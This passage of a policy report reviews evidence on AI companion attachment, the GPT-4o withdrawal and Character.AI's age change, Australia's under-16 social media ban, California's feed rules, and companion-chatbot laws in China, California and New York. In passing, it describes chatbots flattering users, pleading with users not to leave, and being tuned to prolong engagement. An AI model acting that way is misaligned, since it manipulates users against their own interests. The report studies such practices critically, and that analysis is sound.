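Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway between the neutral version and the one that produced the most attachment.

The trial also measured how many people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. The pattern describes trends over four weeks and is far from a diagnosis. The warmer versions made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing, so the trial shows that design can increase attachment but not that the attachment did harm.

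A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found even less cause for concern. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

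None of these trials can rule out serious dependence in a small minority. Most participants were ordinary adults who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day because a study required it. If researchers asked 1,000 ordinary adults to play a slot machine for five minutes a day, they would probably see very few gambling problems after a month.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Those who kept up an AI companionship had lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with other people. But only 439 users answered the second survey, and the researchers could only partly correct for that. People losing touch with friends for other reasons may also have relied more on a companion. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether.

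### Users' own accounts

The clearest descriptions of compulsive use come from people who say they have experienced it. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about addiction to chatbots, of which 197 mentioned symptoms. In 55% of those 197, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts and behaviour. About a third described conflict with schoolwork, relationships or other parts of life, 23% described failed attempts to cut down, and 19% described feeling bad when unable to use the chatbot. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and wrote that doing anything other than using it had begun to hurt physically.

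These posts describe compulsive use. The researchers looked specifically for posts about addiction, so their percentages don't show how common it is among users in general. The percentages also don't show how much of it the chatbot caused, because many of these people had other difficulties, such as a long-standing habit of excessive daydreaming. But the posts are good evidence that some people want to stop and can't.

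Escape into role-play was more common than attachment to a companion. Shen and colleagues classed 125 entries as role-play, where people built endless stories with many characters, and 86 as attachment. A rule against simulated affection would do little for someone who stays up until 4 am writing these stories.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did a much larger study, *Frictionless Love*. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out 8,207 interactions with companions. They also used the model to list the 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms that users described, and to check for signs of addiction. Romantic companions were often linked to changes in mood (38% of interactions). Coaching companions were more often linked to disruption of daily life (25%) than romantic ones were.

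The model applied addiction labels on slight evidence. One user wrote of blushing and being distracted at work after sending a companion a picture of a burrito, and the model labelled this as a benefit, a harm and two signs of addiction. People checked a sample and found the model's labels for addiction signs 80% accurate, but a post can match the definition of a sign without its author having a problem.

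Agarwal and colleagues kept only fairly popular posts from the Character.AI community, which probably favours dramatic stories. The analysis helps show what users talk about, and it suggests that a companion doesn't have to be romantic to interfere with someone's life. But it can't show whether companions cause addiction, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Relief from loneliness

Companions can make lonely people feel better, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood improved more after talking to warmer versions of their chatbot than to colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better mental health.

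These findings are compatible, because a person can feel less lonely for an hour and be just as lonely a month later. An hour's comfort is still worth something, and few people would criticise a novel for providing only that.

What people talk about may matter as well. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics every day had very slightly worse emotional health after a month than people who discussed British politics. The emotional conversations don't seem to have left people worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the result gives little support to the idea that ordinary adults benefit from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot every day.

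Very isolated people may benefit more than these averages suggest. Even among the posts about addiction, Shen and colleagues found someone who said a chatbot had helped them work through trauma and seek medical help. In Agarwal and colleagues' collection, a user with an eating disorder wrote that a companion had encouraged them to eat and keep taking their medication. A regulator who takes stories of harm seriously should take these seriously too, though neither kind can establish cause.

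### Two weeks without AI

The only randomised evidence on taking chatbots away comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). In that experiment, 306 people gave up AI for two weeks while 319 carried on as usual. Those who gave it up became less lonely than the others and had more social contact.

This result is encouraging but not very strong. If giving up AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in loneliness this large about 3% of the time. The experiment also covered every use of AI, including for work, and most participants were probably not attached to a companion. They had agreed to take part and knew they would get their chatbots back, unlike someone who loses a companion of three years without warning.

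### Replika and GPT-4o

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief. As with OxyContin, the product stayed on sale but lost the feature some people most wanted, which gave them a clear incentive to look elsewhere.

Some Replika users may have moved to a rival app. One of the Reddit communities in Agarwal and colleagues' study is for a competitor, SoulmateAI, and it dates from February 2023, the month of Replika's change, though that could be a coincidence. By the time of the study it had 7,800 members, compared with 81,000 in the Replika community. These figures show no sign of a mass departure, but forum membership is a poor measure of who uses an app.

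GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some people treated it as a friend or partner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. After complaints, the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then ended developers' access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

Users campaigned to save GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users' posts describing trauma, betrayal and "full grief mode". One user believed that "Rui", the character they talked to in ChatGPT, could exist only in GPT-4o.

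Many of the campaigners rejected the new model as cold and robotic, even though it was in the same app and they could start talking to it straight away. People attached to one particular character may not accept any replacement, even one that is good enough for people who use a chatbot to pass the time. A close substitute is therefore less likely to help the users most affected by the loss.

The posts are weak evidence of how many people felt this way. Rauh and colleagues report that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week in 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had posted about their grief, there would have been more than 8,000 posts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* found no earlier published study that had measured the claims behind the campaign.

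Grief is also hard to interpret. People grieve when they lose a friend or a dog that was good for them, but someone dependent on a harmful product may also be distressed to lose it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how users were doing six months later, including whether they were sleeping, working and seeing other people.

OpenAI's two-stage withdrawal could help with this. Free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025, but paying users soon got it back and kept it for longer. If surveys had tracked both groups' wellbeing from before the change, researchers could see whether the groups diverged that autumn and whether paying users' wellbeing changed in the same way when they lost the model too. Paying users are probably more attached on average, so researchers would need to compare people who had used GPT-4o in similar ways.

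### Character.AI and three Chinese chatbots

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. It is unclear how many of them gave up companions, claimed to be older or moved to another chatbot. Moving would have been simple, since teenagers can easily reach general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. When Kirk and colleagues asked British adults about using AI for companionship or emotional support, these chatbots were more common than dedicated companion apps (68% compared with 5%), though teenagers may have different habits.

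As with Britain's stake caps, the age limit makes the withdrawal a promising natural experiment. Researchers could check whether loneliness, sleep or time with friends changed among 17-year-old users but not among 18-year-olds, who kept their access. They would have to ask users about every chatbot they use, because Character.AI's records wouldn't identify minors who switched to a rival or gave a false age.

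The results might differ by type of user. Shen and colleagues suggest that a substitute activity may work better for people addicted to role-play than for people with other chatbot addictions. A teenager who mainly wants stories could perhaps turn to writing or games, but one who thinks of a character as a girlfriend may find those a poor replacement.

Three large Chinese chatbots (ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao) suspended their companion features in July 2026. China also introduced rules on AI companions that year. Because all three acted in the same month, users could not simply move from one to another. The suspension therefore resembles Norway's removal of slot machines more closely than Character.AI's change did, since Norwegian players also lost nearly all the close substitutes at once. However, smaller apps may have gained some users, and people can often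 get a general-purpose chatbot to play a character by asking.

How much grief or switching followed in China is unclear, and it will be hard to measure because the suspension affected the whole country. Researchers could use the method applied to OxyContin and compare provinces where companion use had been common with provinces where it had been rare. Wellbeing should have improved more in the high-use provinces if companions had been harming people, and worsened more there if they had been helping. Only a large effect would show up in provincial averages, so a survey that followed known companion users would be more likely to detect a change.

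### Making a withdrawal easier

Companies could reduce the distress of a withdrawal by giving notice. One #Keep4o user wrote that they wished they could have said goodbye. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although it took extra time. Few of them felt worse for it, though 16% of those who had used the coldest version did.

Knox and colleagues suggest ending a user's relationship with an AI companion with a happy story. They give the example of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which upset many children. But a well-cared-for Tamagotchi sometimes grew up, found a partner and moved away.

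## Age bans and design rules for social media feeds

Australia and California have both tried to protect children from recommendation feeds, Australia through an age limit and California through design rules. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has barred under-16s from having accounts on ten social media platforms. California's AB 1709, which takes effect in January 2027, lets under-16s keep their accounts if the platform removes features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. More governments have followed Australia so far. Ofcom's *UK and Australia join forces to better protect citizens online* (2026) describes British preparations for a similar limit, and *Under pressure from Australia* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dozens of countries have introduced bans for minors or are working on them.

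### How Australia's age limit works

The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applies the law to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. These platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from opening or keeping accounts. Platforms that don't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$34.5 million), according to Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). Children and their parents face no penalty.

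Australia's age limit applies only to accounts. GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026) explains that children can still see anything a platform shows without a login. A 14-year-old with no account can still open YouTube, watch a video and let the next one start automatically. The law can therefore take away messages from friends while leaving part of the feed in place, which is odd if the feed is the main worry.

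### Five million closed accounts

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that it had blocked more than 750,000 accounts by the end of June. Five months later its total was 1,536,000. Some of the later accounts were probably ones Meta had missed earlier, and others may have been opened by children who had already lost one.

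These counts are a poor measure of how many children lost access. In the eSafety Commissioner's official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), 34.7% of 10- to 15-year-olds who had an account before the limit said a platform had shut one down within three months. Australia has about two million children of that age, and roughly half had an account, so fewer than 400,000 of them noticed a closure. Five million closed accounts would average more than 12 for each of those children. Many were probably dormant or duplicate accounts. Others may have belonged to younger children, or to adults whose age a platform had misjudged.

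### What children were doing three months later

The evaluators, working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the limit began and again in March and April 2026. They asked about the previous four weeks.

| | Used with own account, before | After | Used at all, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
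| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using these platforms fell by only a twentieth. About 13% of all the children went from having an account to having none. Most of them kept using the platforms without one, and only 3% of all the children both lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Snapchat was the only platform whose use fell by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because it is much less useful than YouTube to someone who can't log in.

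Children also used social media about as often as before, with around three in five using it at least daily. The evaluators didn't ask about hours until the second survey, so they can't tell whether children were spending less time on it.

Other surveys found widespread use. South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reports a British study in which 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media after three months. The opinion piece *Adding to failure* (Kampmark, 2026) gives that study's sample as 408 people aged 12 to 17, so the number of 12- to 15-year-olds surveyed may have been quite small. Particle.news' *Australia’s Under‑16 Social Media Ban Faces Widespread Evasion* reports a poll for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, in which 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts still had access. The official survey implies a figure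 of about 70%.

The ban had therefore achieved little by April 2026, before Meta doubled its count of blocked accounts. The evaluators planned another survey for November and December 2026, which should show whether the later closures made more difference.

### Messaging, games and parents

Some children may have moved to other products. The share who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. The share who used Pinterest, which the limit doesn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, although the limit covers Reddit.

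Children didn't report using AI chatbots, assistants or companions more often. That mildly eases the worry that a social media ban would send children to AI companions. But the question combined companions with the chatbots that children use for homework, so it could have missed a shift from one to the other. Most children could also still use their feeds, so few needed a substitute.

The timing of the surveys makes all these changes hard to interpret. The first took place at the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second during term, when children may message their friends more anyway. The evaluators could have checked this, because their follow-up sample included about 200 young people who were 16 or older and could legally have accounts, but they left this group out of the analysis. If daily messaging rose just as much in that group, the age limit probably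 wasn't the reason.

Among parents whose children used social media, the share who didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed the law had ended it. Xiao had the same worry about parents and loot boxes in Belgium.

More hopefully, social media began to seem less universal to children. The share who thought most people their age used it fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. One child aged 10 to 12 wrote that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". If children stay on a feed partly because all their friends are on it, this change in perception could eventually matter more than the closed accounts. But these beliefs changed much faster than behaviour did, and they may partly reflect the publicity around the law.

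### No measurable change in wellbeing

The evaluation found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. It also found no change in the signs of problematic internet use that children reported, such as going without sleep to stay online. Parents thought their children were slightly less bothered when they couldn't go online.

Most children (65%) said the limit had no effect on them, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before the limit began, 44% had expected a negative effect. Some of those who reported a negative effect found it harder to keep in touch with people.

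These results can't show whether losing social media helps or harms children, because so few lost it. If the 13% who no longer had an account all improved by 0.3 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for a public policy, the average for all children would rise by only 0.04. The smallest statistically significant change in any of the survey's average scores was 0.09. The evaluators plan a fairer test with larger samples, comparing children who lost their accounts with similar children who kept them. They will also use data recorded by children's phones, which should be more reliable than children's estimates of their own screen time.

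### How platforms check ages

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a date of birth, but Australia's eSafety Commissioner doesn't accept this alone. Identity documents are more accurate, but Australian platforms can't demand government ID because of privacy concerns. Platforms therefore rely heavily on software that estimates age from a photo or video of the user's face or from how they use the account. They also take reports from parents and others.

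The biggest failure was that platforms often did not begin these checks. Half of the children who still had accounts after three months said at least one platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

| Why children still had an account | Share |
|---|---|
| A platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
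| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can make a phone seem to be abroad | 7.4% |

Children could give more than one reason. Australian parents helped much less often than parents in China, who enabled most of the long hours that minors still played. But few Australian children needed help, and parents might well help more if the checks became stricter.

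Face scans let in some users who are too young and block some who are old enough, and reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Suppose a hypothetical scan is right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of two years. A platform could let in anyone who appears to be at least 16, or it could set the threshold at 18 to admit fewer users under 16.

| True age | Passes if the threshold is 16 | Passes if the threshold is 18 |
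|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% | 2% |
| 15 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |

The higher threshold stops nearly all the 14-year-olds, but it also turns away more than two-thirds of the 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account and would then need another way to prove their age. Australia's guidance calls for platforms to let people challenge a mistake, but Meta hasn't published how often its age assessments are wrong.

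A face scan is a much weaker age check when a child can repeat it. SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches* reports that platforms gave users unlimited chances to scan their faces. In the example, a 14-year-old with a 16% chance of passing a single scan has a 58% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, if each result is independent. The results wouldn't be fully independent, because the face is the same each time, but a child can change the lighting or put on make-up. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) also found that some platforms had encouraged users who had already declared they were under 16 to try an age check.

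These problems are fairly easy to fix. A platform could limit the number of attempts and require stronger proof from anyone who had previously given a younger age. Better face-scanning software would help too, but it can't catch children the platform never checks.

### Enforcement

In March 2026 the eSafety Commissioner moved towards enforcement against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its investigations were still open in early December, according to GeekRadar. The regulator has to establish that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and gathering that evidence takes time, according to its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. It can't win a case just by showing that children still have accounts.

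Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law* reports that the government proposed in June to double the maximum fine and let the regulator compel companies to hand over evidence of what they had done. Meta's removals became faster after these moves, which suggests that pressure worked, though its software may also have improved. Reddit and a rights group have challenged the law in Australia's High Court on free-speech grounds, and the court could still strike down the whole law. It heard the case in November and will probably take months to decide.

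Australia is better placed to enforce its age ban than Belgium was to enforce its loot box ban. Its regulator deals with ten large platforms instead of hundreds of games, and it measures how well they comply. But Norway could check its slot machine ban by looking in the shops, while Australia's regulator has to judge the quality of software it doesn't run.

### California's rule on features

AB 1709 began as an Australian-style ban. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have stopped under-16s from creating or keeping accounts and required platforms to verify ages. The privacy group EPIC (2026) worked with legislators to turn the ban into a design rule. The legislature passed the amended bill on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens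 from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

The law prohibits platforms from offering "addictive features" to under-16s. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the law, says these include notifications, endless scrolling, autoplay, "addictive feeds" and any feature that learns from users' behaviour to prolong engagement. California's attorney general will enforce the law. The Citrus Heights Sentinel reports that the August version of the bill allowed fines of up to $50,000 for each affected minor if a company knew the user was under 16, and up to $25,000 if it was negligent in not knowing.

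The last item on Lowenthal's list is the most important. Britain's rules for online slots named specific features, including autoplay, whereas California's definition could also cover features that nobody has invented yet. That breadth also makes it less certain what the definition covers. Almost all recommendation systems learn from users' behaviour, and a company could argue that it wanted to show teenagers better videos rather than keep them watching. Records of its experiments might settle the argument if they show that it chose the version that added the most viewing time.

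The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the amended bill too. It argues that the bill is still a ban on social media for under-16s, because a platform can let a minor keep an account only if it removes these features. It also argues that the bill threatens the privacy and free speech of all Californians. To identify under-16s, a platform may have to check the age of every user, including adults who would rather stay anonymous.

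Lowenthal replies that children will still be able to use platforms without addictive designs. Whether they can will depend on what companies build. Instagram could show teenagers posts from people they follow, newest first, with a button to load more. TikTok without a personalised feed would be a very different product, and the company might prefer to exclude under-16s. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to make similar changes as part of a legal settlement with US states, so at least one large company will probably offer a plainer version.

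EFF's privacy objection is harder to answer, because design rules for children and bans both need age checks. But mistakes harm users less under a design rule. A 17-year-old mistaken for 15 would lose an account in Australia, but would only get a plainer feed in California. A platform could therefore use a cautious threshold without shutting many people out. It could even give everyone the plainer feed by default and check the ages only of people who ask for the other feed.

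### TikTok in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including for adults. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that had launched in France and Spain. Its users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok suspended the rewards within days. It also promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and in August 2024 the Commission made that promise binding and closed the case.

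This was a quick success for design regulation, but TikTok gave up very little, because the scheme was a few weeks old and the main app already kept people using it without paying them.

The Commission's other case concerns that main app. In February 2026, two years after opening the case, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. It also considered the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. TikTok disputed the findings. The company can respond to them or offer changes before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unlike AB 1709, a successful case could change the feed for adults as well as children, so it would not need age checks.

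### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

Lawsuits for damages in the United States have also put pressure on companies over these features. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It was a test case for many similar claims, so the companies had much more at stake than the award. In the same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state had brought over children's safety on the company's platforms.

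A verdict like the one in Los Angeles is poor evidence of how much harm feeds cause in general, because the jury decided what had happened to one person, and lawyers don't choose the person in a test case at random. But verdicts can affect a company's decisions. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child safety claims by dozens of states, according to Net Influencer, and the design changes are part of that deal.

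The settlement makes AB 1709 harder to evaluate. If Meta removes autoplay for teenagers in dozens of states at once, comparing Instagram use in California with use elsewhere would make the law look useless even if the changes worked. Researchers would learn more by studying platforms that the settlement doesn't cover, or by comparing Californians just under 16 with those just over 16.

### Experiments on time spent

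AB 1709 has not yet taken effect, so the best evidence on design rules comes from experiments on feeds and phones. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. A randomly chosen group got an app that let them set daily limits on their use of social media and other tempting apps. Although they could override the limits, they used those apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than other participants over 12 weeks.

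Allcott and colleagues paid another group to cut down for about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, as one would expect if social media use is partly a habit. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that is roughly right, there is a lot of unwanted use for a design rule to remove, but most use doesn't come from self-control problems.

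Changing the feed also affects how long people stay. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. People spent much less time on both platforms, but the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so their total screen time fell by less than their time on Instagram. AB 1709 also covers rival platforms, which should reduce this substitution. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) found that moving X users from a chronological feed to a ranked one increased their engagement.

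The evidence on single features is thinner. In a 2025 study by Schaffner and colleagues, 76 American Netflix users watched less, and in shorter sessions, when autoplay was off. The sample was small, and Netflix episodes are much longer than the clips in a social media feed. When Dekker and colleagues (2025) had people turn off their phones' notifications for a week, their phone use did not fall. Perhaps people who stop getting notifications from an app check it out of habit instead. A law that banned only notifications might therefore achieve very little, while one that also changed the feed would probably reduce use.

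### Experiments on wellbeing

Benefits to wellbeing are smaller and less certain than reductions in time spent on social media. In the 2022 experiment, people who cut down reported fewer signs of addiction, but their overall wellbeing hardly changed.

A much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025), paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. If leaving altogether does so little for the average adult, removing autoplay is unlikely to do much more. But the gain from leaving Instagram seemed to come mainly from women under 25, so some young people may benefit more than average.

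Castelo and colleagues (2025) found bigger improvements when 467 people agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving only calls and texts. Screen time roughly halved, and mental health, wellbeing and attention improved. The block went far beyond any rule on feeds because it also removed news, email and games. The participants volunteered because they wanted to cut down, and they knew whether the block was on, so they may have expected to feel better.

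All these experiments on feeds and phones were done on adults, while the laws in Australia and California concern children. Effects on children could be larger, because they are still developing self-control, or smaller, because their friends would still be online. An experiment that changes one teenager's feed can't show what happens when a law changes the feeds of everyone in their class.

Only about a quarter of Castelo's participants kept the block on for most of the two weeks, even though they had signed up for it. Evidently, many adults who want to use their phones less can't stick to a plan for that long. A rule that changes the product for everyone would not depend on their persistence.

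## Laws on companion chatbots in China, California and New York

Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect users of AI companions by having them told certain facts, mainly that they are talking to a machine and that they have been talking for a long time. There is very little evidence that either message changes what people do. Three governments have now gone further. China forbids companies from aiming to make users dependent, California will limit how long children can chat, and New York will ban twelve features for under-18s, including flattery and claims to have emotions.

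Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to refer people who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also include extra protections for minors, such as parental controls and "reasonable measures" against sexual content. California and New York have since passed second, stricter laws.

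### China's rules

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't do this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises that the measures probably don't reach companies based abroad.

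The measures, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full, prohibit companies from making replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of their service. This is the closest any of the three governments has come to banning engagement optimisation. But the rule applies to a company's goals, and a company that trains a model on users' ratings can produce a clingy companion without intending to.

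Another article covers results as well, since it bans pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. To enforce it, a regulator might have to show that the chatbot harmed someone's relationships, which researchers have struggled to do even with a year of survey data.

The strictest rule for minors bans virtual partners and virtual relatives. Users under 14 need a parent's consent for other companions. Companies must also provide a "minor mode" in which parents can block particular characters, restrict spending and see a summary of their child's use. The mode must offer time limits, but the measures don't set a number of hours, whereas China limits minors to three hours a week of online games.

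Most of the duties that also cover adults are forms of harm reduction. Companies must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up if the user shows signs of dependence. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The full text applies this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone describe it as only for users who seem dependent.

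Two less noticed rules may be among the most useful. Companies must let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to stop them. That would rule out the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye. Companies must also announce a service's closure in advance if they can, as some GPT-4o users wished OpenAI had done. The measures set no minimum notice period.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large technology company, and it applies only to violations that damage someone's life or health. But the authorities can also order a company to shut down the service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. China can therefore put pressure on a few app stores instead of pursuing every developer, an option that Belgium neglected with loot boxes.

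### California's time limits

California's first law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It required companies that knew a user was a minor to disclose that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). People harmed by violations can sue (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

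Governor Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death in 2025. Only four legislators voted against the law, according to figures in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The main duties start on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits under-18s to one hour in a single session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. It also requires companies to turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these default settings.

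The time limit therefore applies to the child unless a parent changes it. In China, parents had to break the rules to let a child play games for longer, whereas parents in California will only have to change a setting. The default could still matter a great deal, because people seldom adjust such settings unprompted. It will also protect children whose parents never look at the app, and those children may need it most.

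The daily limit has two gaps. It applies to each company separately, so a child who has used up two hours with one companion can open another company's app. It also allows 14 hours a week, nearly five times what China allows for online games. For some teenagers, though, the limit could be stricter than legislators intended. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which Eichen and Leong think will include some general-purpose chatbots. If they are right, a student could use up the two hours on chemistry homework.

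The memory rule is weaker for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can resume old conversations as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. A company may also turn memory on by default if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot behaviour towards children, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, praising the child excessively, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

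Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company will have to assess the risks to children and document what it did to reduce them. It must also have an independent audit by 2029 and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. That probably includes most companies that make only companion apps, so the products most clearly designed to make users attached may go unaudited the longest.

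The timetable also seems to contain a mistake. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until July. Unless legislators fix this, California will have neither the three-hour break reminder nor the new time limits for six months.

### New York's twelve features

New York's first law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires crisis protocols and regular notices that the user is talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. Governor Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

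The text that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to under-18s. Six concern chatbots that act like people. A chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
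- express personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted
- mislead minors about being a machine.

A seventh rule bars chatbots from using health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Three more cover sexual material, encouraging dangerous behaviour such as self-harm, and encouraging users to keep secrets or avoid seeking help. Another bans outputs that put engagement ahead of the product's safety guardrails. The last lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors to the list of restricted features.

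Several of these terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). If a 15-year-old asks about her essay and the chatbot calls it excellent, that might be flattery or an accurate assessment. California's rule against praise "disproportionate to the context" is also imprecise, but a court can at least compare the praise with its context.

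The rule on personal information could also make chatbots less useful. A student who mentioned her dyslexia last week would apparently have to mention it again before a chatbot could adapt its explanations. The law also bars chatbots from presenting themselves as fictional human characters, which could end most role-play for minors, including a harmless conversation with Sherlock Holmes. That may be partly deliberate, because some people use role-play compulsively too.

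California requires only reasonable measures to prevent most bad outputs, but New York's ban has no such qualification. This difference matters because a language model's replies vary, and no developer can guarantee that none will flatter the user. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to teenagers in New York and one in 10,000 is flattering. If each of those 100 replies counted as a violation, the maximum penalty, at $25,000 each, would be $2.5 million a day. A court might instead treat the whole feature as one violation, because the law describes "design features" that generate such outputs.

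The rule on engagement is narrow. It seems to let a company maximise the time teenagers spend chatting as long as this doesn't override its safety guardrails, which the company largely chooses itself.

### Design regulation that works like a ban

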